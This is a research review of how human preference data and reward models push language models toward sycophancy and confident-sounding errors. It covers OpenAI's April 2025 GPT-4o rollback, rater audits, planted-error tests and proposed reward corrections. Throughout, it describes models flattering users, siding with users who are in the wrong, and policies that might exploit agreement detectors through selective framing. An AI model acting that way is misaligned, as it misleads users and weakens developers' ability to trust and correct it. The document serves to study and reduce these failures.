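Both methods also rely on the existing preferences to judge quality. If raters chose a false answer because it was persuasive, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour a more confident version of that answer. PPO-C does much the same through the reward model's score. A confident tone is also harder to remove before scoring than a number at the end of an answer, because it runs through the whole text.

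### Why removing agreement went wrong

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding to each question a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They first looked at questions that each reward model got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer on these questions, the models favoured it in between 24% (Skywork Qwen 8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of cases.

They then built a direction from answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed, and subtracted it from the reward model's activations. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets. Agreement is harmful when the user is wrong and the reward model gets the question right on its own, and helpful when the user is right and the model gets the question wrong on its own.

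| Reward model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Helpful, before | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |

The correction removed much more helpful agreement than harmful agreement. The researchers conclude that agreement and useful information share a direction in the activations, so subtracting it removes both. They class sycophancy, unlike length and hedging, as a "high-complexity" bias that is hard to fix with simple linear corrections.

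Some of this loss would occur even if the direction that encodes agreement encoded nothing else. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to the answer it judges correct and 2 points to the answer the user suggests. It will choose the user's answer whether or not that answer is true. Removing the bonus for agreement corrects the errors made when the user is wrong and the reward model is right, but it introduces errors when the user is right and the reward model is wrong. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often users are right when the reward model is wrong, which can't be determined by analyzing the activations.

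Removing the bias completely should also have brought harmful agreement close to zero, since the reward models could answer those questions without the user's suggestion, but the average fell only from 44% to 38%. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%, while its helpful agreement fell from 96% to 28%. So subtracting the direction left most of the agreement bias in place and removed something useful. This fits the researchers' explanation better than the fall in helpful agreement alone does.

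### Whether the bias or the method is at fault

A further test seems to support the distinction between simple and complex biases, although the classification task was different for each bias. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort activations into two groups and measured its success by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00 for length, where the classifier had to separate verbose answers from concise ones. For sycophancy, where the classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77.

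The sycophancy test is much harder than the length test because it requires telling true answers from false ones. A comparable test for length would separate useful detail from padding, and a sycophancy test comparable to the existing length test would separate agreement from disagreement. The sycophancy test suggests that removing one direction will not easily separate good agreement from bad, but it doesn't show that agreement itself is harder to find than length.

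The choice of direction also matters. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the last layer's weights with essentially the same formula, but estimates the direction from how the activations vary with a feature across ordinary preference data, and uses a separately chosen strength for each feature. The average gains on three bias benchmarks were 6 to 16 points with these directions, but only 0.4 to 0.6 points when the same formula was used with directions from another part of the system. A poor result from one linear correction is therefore weak evidence against linear corrections in general.

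BiasReducer's results for sycophancy are promising, though limited. The researchers trained two small policies against a reward model called RM-Mistral and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. Training with the original reward model raised the sycophancy score from 0.06 to 0.08 for one policy and 0.11 for the other. With the edited reward model, the scores fell to 0.04 and 0.03, and judged quality was about the same or better. But sycophancy was rare from the start, the edit could change several features at once, and a language model was the only judge. The experiment also didn't measure whether the policies still agreed with users who were right, which is where the earlier correction failed.

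Most of the tests in *One Bias After Another* use questions with known answers, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. Their sycophancy test covers only users who suggest a factual answer, a much narrower problem than the general flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A developer could build a direction for flattery from just two versions of each answer to a set of open questions. But without known answers, it would be hard to tell whether removing the direction had also removed agreement the user deserved.

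## Rewards for agreeing with the user: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Four days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the new version because it flattered users and took their side too readily. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward, then relied on much the same ratings to judge the result.

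### What changed in the reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

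Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small shift in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the primary signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 lower, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, the flattering answer's total score is 0.05 lower. At 70% of the weight, it is 0.05 higher. For a reference policy that flatters 20% of the time and a β of 0.05, this increase in weight raises the share of flattering answers at the optimum from 8% to 40%.

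These figures are invented, because OpenAI's posts don't give the weights. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It describes no experiment that removes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from user ratings. ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the update shipped

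The new model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

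OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. These users seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before its release. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and launched the update because users had responded well. It later said this decision was wrong.

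OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said it would also test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more influence, consider an opt-in trial phase and publish the known limitations of each update.

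### A bias that user tests confirm

The reward inherits its bias toward agreement from user ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that take their side, a reward based on those ratings will favour such answers, and an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings will also favour the new model.

Yet user feedback also helped to reveal the problem within days of the full release. People may like a flattering answer when they rate it but dislike repeated flattery after a weekend, which is how OpenAI explained the failure in its first post. The update also reached far more people than the A/B test had, and some of them may have objected from the start.

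Sharma and colleagues had found signs of this bias two years earlier. In their regression on Anthropic's preference data, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. With all 23 features, the regression predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model).

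They then tested the conflict between truth and agreement directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and grouped them into eight levels of difficulty, according to how likely Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, considered each one to be true. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three replies:

- a bare correction, which says only that the user is wrong;
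- an explained correction, which also gives the reasons;
- a sycophantic answer that argues for the misconception, chosen by a preference model as the best of 4,096 samples.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers above corrections without explanations 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, since a correction without reasons isn't very helpful. The model usually scored corrections with explanations highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored sycophantic answers above these 45% of the time.

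Five crowd-workers also compared each sycophantic answer with the explained correction, without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers had no stake in the user's belief but still sometimes failed to recognise a well-argued falsehood, so replacing users' ratings with independent raters' ratings would not be enough.

Sharma and colleagues also put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the preference model scored it. This made the model's choices less sycophantic, so it could already distinguish truth from agreement somewhat better than its ordinary scores reflected.

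### Agreement that users deserve

To separate deserved agreement from sycophancy, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, used a language model to judge the validity of each user's claim before judging how the answer responded to it. They applied this to three sets of human preferences. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

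| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data does not support the claim that raters generally reward flattery, because their preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is right.

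A weak preference can still matter after optimisation. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, excluding pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if most of that preference is justified, a reward model may learn the simpler rule of rewarding agreement.

The figure of +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the most relevant to the GPT-4o update, because Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards than independent labelling, since people who hold a false belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it. The difference between Arena and the other two datasets fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in their questions, answers and instructions, which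 could also explain the difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of sycophancy. One is the written criteria that a language model uses when it replaces human raters. They trained a small Llama model using criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained using criteria that played these values down. The other source is personalisation, which OpenAI's first post had proposed increasing as one of its remedies. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

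### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

Many of the conversations that worried OpenAI were about personal decisions, which have no answer key to check a model's response against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead compared models' responses with the judgement of uninvolved people. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, 11 language models still sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

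Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

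Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version under the same title, gives detailed ratings for one of the imagined experiments and for the live chat. These are the differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions, as a percentage of the non-sycophantic average:

| Participants' response | Imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
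| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

A developer who had only the first four rows would conclude that the sycophantic model was better. Participants were also about equally likely to call the two models objective or fair, so asking raters to reward objectivity might not help much.

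Changing the tone doesn't seem to help either. A warm, informal style had no significant effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. A correction that stops rewarding friendly phrases could therefore leave the effect of taking the user's side intact.

The live chat is an imperfect test of ratings because it compares an AI that always defends the user with one told to treat their actions as morally unacceptable. People might prefer the first of these but like a balanced adviser best. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They were especially likely to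 say it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar penalty for objectivity. Participants rated their trust in an assistant designed to be objective at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for an ordinary one. The ordinary assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of two deliberately sycophantic versions, perhaps because it was already fairly sycophantic.

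### When optimisation increases agreement

Raters' preference for responses that agree with the user doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model for best-of-N sampling, the selected responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But reinforcement learning with the same preference model increased some forms of sycophancy, including praise for writing the user said they liked.

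Shapira and colleagues derive the condition that decides the direction. Take a question on which the user has a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. At the optimum:

odds of agreement = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and agreement increases when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If β is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so comparing average rewards can give the wrong prediction.

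Suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, scores 5. The average is 1 for corrections and 0.5 for agreement, so the reward model seems to favour the truth. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, training has this effect:

| β | Factor on the odds of agreement | Share of agreeing answers at the optimum |
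|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 59% |

An audit that compared average scores would have approved this reward model.

The same paper traces the difference in average reward to the raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers. If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, the difference equals the average log-odds with which they choose agreement in those comparisons. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest, they choose it 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds are still slightly negative (−0.09), because the log-odds in the remaining tenth are so far below zero.

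To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the answers with open reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N chose sycophantic answers more often as N increased, and on the others it chose them less often. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of change and helps explain how one reward model can increase sycophancy in some cases and reduce it in others.

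The exact share of prompts is less certain, because the instructions for generating agreeing and correcting answers differed and the researchers did not control for length or tone. The agreeing answers may also have been more encouraging or assertive. The reward models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy and otherwise changes as little as possible:

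corrected reward = reward − λ, if the user is mistaken and the answer agrees with them

All other answers keep their original reward. The penalty for a given prompt is λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example with β at 1, λ is 1.76, which brings the share of agreeing answers back from 59% to 20%. The paper proves that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree with the mistaken user no more often than the reference policy does. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among the agreeing answers or among the correcting ones.

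The correction limits sycophancy to its level before training but does not remove it. That level may be high, since Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the paper suggests one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps agreement from rising on average, though it could still rise on some prompts.

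Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That result supports penalising agreement in general, but no one has tested whether Shapira and colleagues' minimal correction preserves more of what is useful.

### Knowing when the user is wrong

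The correction depends on judging whether the answer agrees with the user and whether the user is mistaken. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model or a small classifier, but they warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing. Cheng and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them. A detector of agreement with stated beliefs would miss this reply because it contradicts the user's statement, even though it tells them what they want to hear.

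The second judgement separates this correction from a general penalty on agreement, and in the experiments it came from the answer key. Without an answer key, a developer needs a classifier for false beliefs, which will sometimes cause agreement with correct users to be penalised. Suppose that 1,000 users state a belief and 200 of them are wrong. A classifier that is 90% accurate for both groups will flag 180 of the mistaken users and 80 of the correct ones. If the policy would have agreed with a flagged correct user 95% of the time, a penalty of 1.76 with β at 1 lowers that to 77%. The correction does not protect the 20 mistaken users whom the classifier misses, and they may well hold the most plausible misconceptions.

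Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader is one attempt at such a classifier. In two tests, its verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human judgements about 92% and 93% of the time. Since people supplied those judgements, the grader could reproduce their misconceptions. It also has separate labels for claims that are contested, based on values or impossible to verify, whereas the correction requires a yes-or-no answer. In one of Shapira and colleagues' example prompts, the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

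For factual questions, a developer who can reliably tell when users are wrong could also reward correct answers directly. The correction is most useful where a classifier can recognise a mistaken belief but the reward model still scores agreement too highly. Much of what went wrong in April 2025 does not fit that description. Someone who is angry with a relative or about to leave a job on impulse may not have said anything false, and whether to encourage them depends on facts about their life that neither the reward model nor the classifier has.

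## Checking annotators against experts and planted errors

The expert testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had only that impression to weigh against favourable user ratings. An audit of the raters can quantify such an impression. The auditor can have more careful people judge the same answers, plant mistakes and count how many the raters miss, or search a whole dataset for features that predict the raters' choices. Finding a bias that a reward model inherited from its raters requires a standard other than the raters' own votes, which experts and planted mistakes provide.

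### Assertive answers seem more accurate

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether an answer's tone changes how many errors raters see in it. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask the models for a cautious tone, an assertive tone, simple words or complex language, and included a fifth version with no such instruction. They collected 7,200 annotations on the resulting 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Other groups rated overall quality and tone.

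The hidden instructions could also have changed how many errors the answers really contained, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. These are the shares of answers in which each group found errors, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
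|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

Crowdworkers reported about a third as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the researchers found twice as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. A reward model trained on judgements like the crowdworkers' would probably learn to treat an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy.

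Complex language had no comparable effect on factual judgements. The crowdworkers marked about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer. But the crowdworkers missed most of the repetition in both assertive and complex answers. Spotting repetition takes no outside knowledge, so ignorance of the subject can't fully explain what they missed.

Judging from the percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each instruction. Crowdworkers under-reported factual errors by 5 percentage points in cautious answers and by 22 in assertive ones. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for that 17-point gap is about 2 to 32 points. The gap in under-reporting between assertive answers and those written without an instruction could easily be due to chance.

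The researchers knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The answers were also not counterfactual pairs, since the cautious ones tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that the median worker took less than three minutes to check two answers for all seven kinds of error.

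An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 900 answers, helps explain why factual errors have so little influence on ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues also showed raters some answers written for a different question. The raters marked these as less factual, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their impression of the whole answer seems to have affected how they judged each part. In the main experiment, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, though good answers may sound more assertive for legitimate reasons.

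### Having experts judge public preference data again

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes a larger comparison using MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 preference pairs. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. In 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs, and in another 14.4%, one group chose a winner while the other judged the pair a tie.

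A developer who switched from crowd labels to expert labels would therefore reverse about one in 11 of these preferences. Jha calls this a minimum because pairs with unanimous judges are probably easier. Across the whole dataset, the share ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how the analysis treats split votes. The disagreement barely affected which of six language models came out best, because it largely averaged out over thousands of pairs. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, so the reversals could still matter if they tend to favour one feature, such as a confident tone. Jha doesn't examine which features the reversed pairs share.

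Language models don't seem to be a good substitute for the experts. Jha had three open models judge the MultiPref answers, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

Surge AI, which sells human annotation, reports much more disagreement. It checked 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter chose an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The example is convincing, but the percentage is hard to interpret. Random votes would produce about 50% disagreement, so 52% would mean that Arena votes are unrelated to quality as Surge AI judges it. The company doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who judged them, and it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are poor.

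### Planting known mistakes

An auditor who plants a mistake knows the right answer before anyone judges it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this method at OpenAI to test the people who rated ChatGPT's code. The test works as follows:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug and writes a description of it.
2. A second contractor, who doesn't know about the bug, reviews the code.
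3. Other contractors read the review alongside the description and judge whether the reviewer found the bug.

The reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They still found far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. After reading the reviews, McAleese and colleagues concluded that people missed bugs mainly because they made too few comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library and some bugs were hard to see.

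The researchers then ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its criticism lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second contractor rated answers called flawless without seeing any criticism. The first raters had evidently missed many errors. But the critic sometimes invented bugs, so its comments may also have persuaded some contractors to mark down good answers.

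Recent planted-error tests often examine language models instead of human raters. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked a language model to find them. The model found 50% of the errors when it read one document at a time but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported absurd errors that weren't there. It found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of changes that reversed a sentence's meaning. A developer who uses software to check raters therefore has to verify each reported error against the text.

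A planted error can also be a claim that goes beyond its evidence. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes this kind of error among the alterations it makes to research papers to test automated reviewers. For example, "performs comparably to prior methods" becomes "consistently surpasses all prior methods". The same alteration would suit tests of human raters. To measure the effect of tone, an auditor could plant the same false claim in a confident answer and a hedged one, show each version to different raters and compare how often they miss it. This would avoid the differences in length and content that complicate the results for assertive and cautious answers.

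### Searching a whole dataset for what raters reward

To plant errors, researchers must first decide which ones to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead use software to find features in the preference data. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then breaks these differences into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature after reading pairs in which it is especially strong, and a smaller model checks whether the description fits other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

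Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. The table shows some of the features they found and the change in win rate, in percentage points, when an answer has the feature:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
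| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |

Reddit users rewarded definitive answers, while PRISM annotators, who discussed contested subjects such as abortion and religion, penalized definitive opinions. A correction for confidence that suits one dataset could therefore make another worse. In predicting raters' choices, the features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. When annotators wrote down their reasons, at least one of the four active features matched those reasons in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features.

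An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, uses a language model to condense preference data into a short list of written principles. In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, it found fewer significant preferences and missed the most useful finding, a preference against refusals. In the pairs where that preference was strongest, one answer had typically refused a harmful request and the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

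The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other subjects stayed within the original margin of error. Relabelling therefore helped the reward model, but the researchers did not train a policy with it.

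Reversing labels worked here because refusing was usually right in the pairs the software selected. Doing the same for uncertainty in HH-RLHF would be a mistake, because some hedged answers lost for being evasive, while others may have lost even though their caution was justified. The search can't distinguish these cases. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their method can detect that raters dislike hedging, but someone still has to check whether the confident answers were true.

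### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose an auditor shows raters counterfactual pairs of equal quality, one version confident and the other hedged. If tone has no effect, raters will choose the confident version 50% of the time. To detect a true preference of p, the auditor needs this many independent pairs:

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For a preference of 55%, the formula becomes (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0025, or about 780 pairs. Halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number:

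| True preference for the feature | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs per feature, which was enough for the large effects they found. But an audit of that size would detect a 55% preference only about one time in six. Detecting the 53% preference that Prolific estimated for more sycophantic conversations would take about 2,200 pairs.

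Jha reports an audit that was at first too small to show whether one of the language models agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts. The first estimate was 3.2 points more agreement with crowdworkers, but the 95% interval included zero. After the sample doubled, the estimate was 5.2 points and the interval excluded zero.

The figure of 780 pairs is for testing a single feature. If 32 features are tested and the chance of any false alarm among them is kept at 5%, each test needs about 1,600 pairs (using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests). Both figures assume that the correct preference rate is 50%. If the two versions may differ in quality, the correct rate has to come from experts, and their rate is also an estimate. Distinguishing a 55% rate among crowdworkers from a 50% rate among experts takes about 1,560 pairs per group if the groups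 judge separate samples. Giving both groups the same pairs can reduce this number.

Judgements by the same person are not independent. Suppose that 20 raters judge 39 pairs each, and that any two judgements by one rater have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average judgement then grows by a factor of 1 + 38 × 0.05 = 2.9, called the design effect. The 780 judgements carry only as much information as about 270 independent ones, so it is better to recruit more raters than to give each one more pairs. Repeated attempts to find the same planted error are not independent either, so the study of altered research papers grouped its results by error, of which there were 145.

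Experts are the main expense in such an audit. Crowdworkers would cost £234 for 780 judgements, at the £0.30 per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid for overall ratings. If experts spent as long on each pair as the code reviews took at OpenAI, 780 pairs would take them 650 hours.

### Using the results in training

Relabelling is the simplest use of an audit. The Arena experiment shows that it can correct a reward model when a feature nearly always means the rejected answer was better. To correct a bias towards confident answers, however, experts would have to relabel pairs one by one. They could concentrate on pairs in which the preferred answer sounds much more confident than the rejected one, since those are the most likely to be mislabelled.

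Reweighting keeps the labels but gives some raters more influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to estimate each rater's reliability and the true preference together from the raters' conflicting labels. This helps against careless raters but could make a shared bias worse. If three of five raters regularly fall for confident errors, the procedure will tend to treat their choice as the true preference and give the other two less weight. Weighting raters by how many planted errors they catch would avoid this, because those errors are known independently of the raters' labels.

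A developer can also add a rater-error term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × [confidence of A − confidence of B])

The audit supplies b, which is 0.20 for a 55% preference. The reward model then learns r with b held fixed, and the developer trains the policy on r alone. This resembles ODIN's length head, except that the size of the bias comes from the audit instead of the preference data. Unlike a correction estimated from average scores, an audited b lets confident answers keep the reward they earn by being correct more often.

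A single value of b is probably too simple, though, because raters who overlook errors in assertive answers reward confidence more when the answer is wrong. Using separate values for right and wrong answers would again require knowing which training answers are wrong. Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues trained with such a term.

Better instructions might prevent some of the errors. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores reflected nearly every kind of error more closely when raters had checked for those errors first. But a checklist only helps with errors that raters notice, and crowdworkers with a similar checklist still missed most factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers suggest training raters and paying them for accuracy, but they didn't test either idea. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also studies how to motivate annotators and how to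 check whether their labels fit the Bradley-Terry model.

There is some evidence that more careful labelling improves reward models in general. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human verification with language models that follow the verified examples, and reports substantial gains on every benchmark it uses. These gains don't show whether verification removes a preference for confidence. Giving raters a critic such as CriticGPT helps them write more complete reviews, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether this leads to better policies. They warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

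### Shared bias, taste and unnatural errors

Experts may have the same bias as crowdworkers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. On those mammograms, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. This suggests that expertise reduces this kind of error without eliminating it, although deferring to a machine is different from believing a confident sentence. Style can also influence careful evaluators. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

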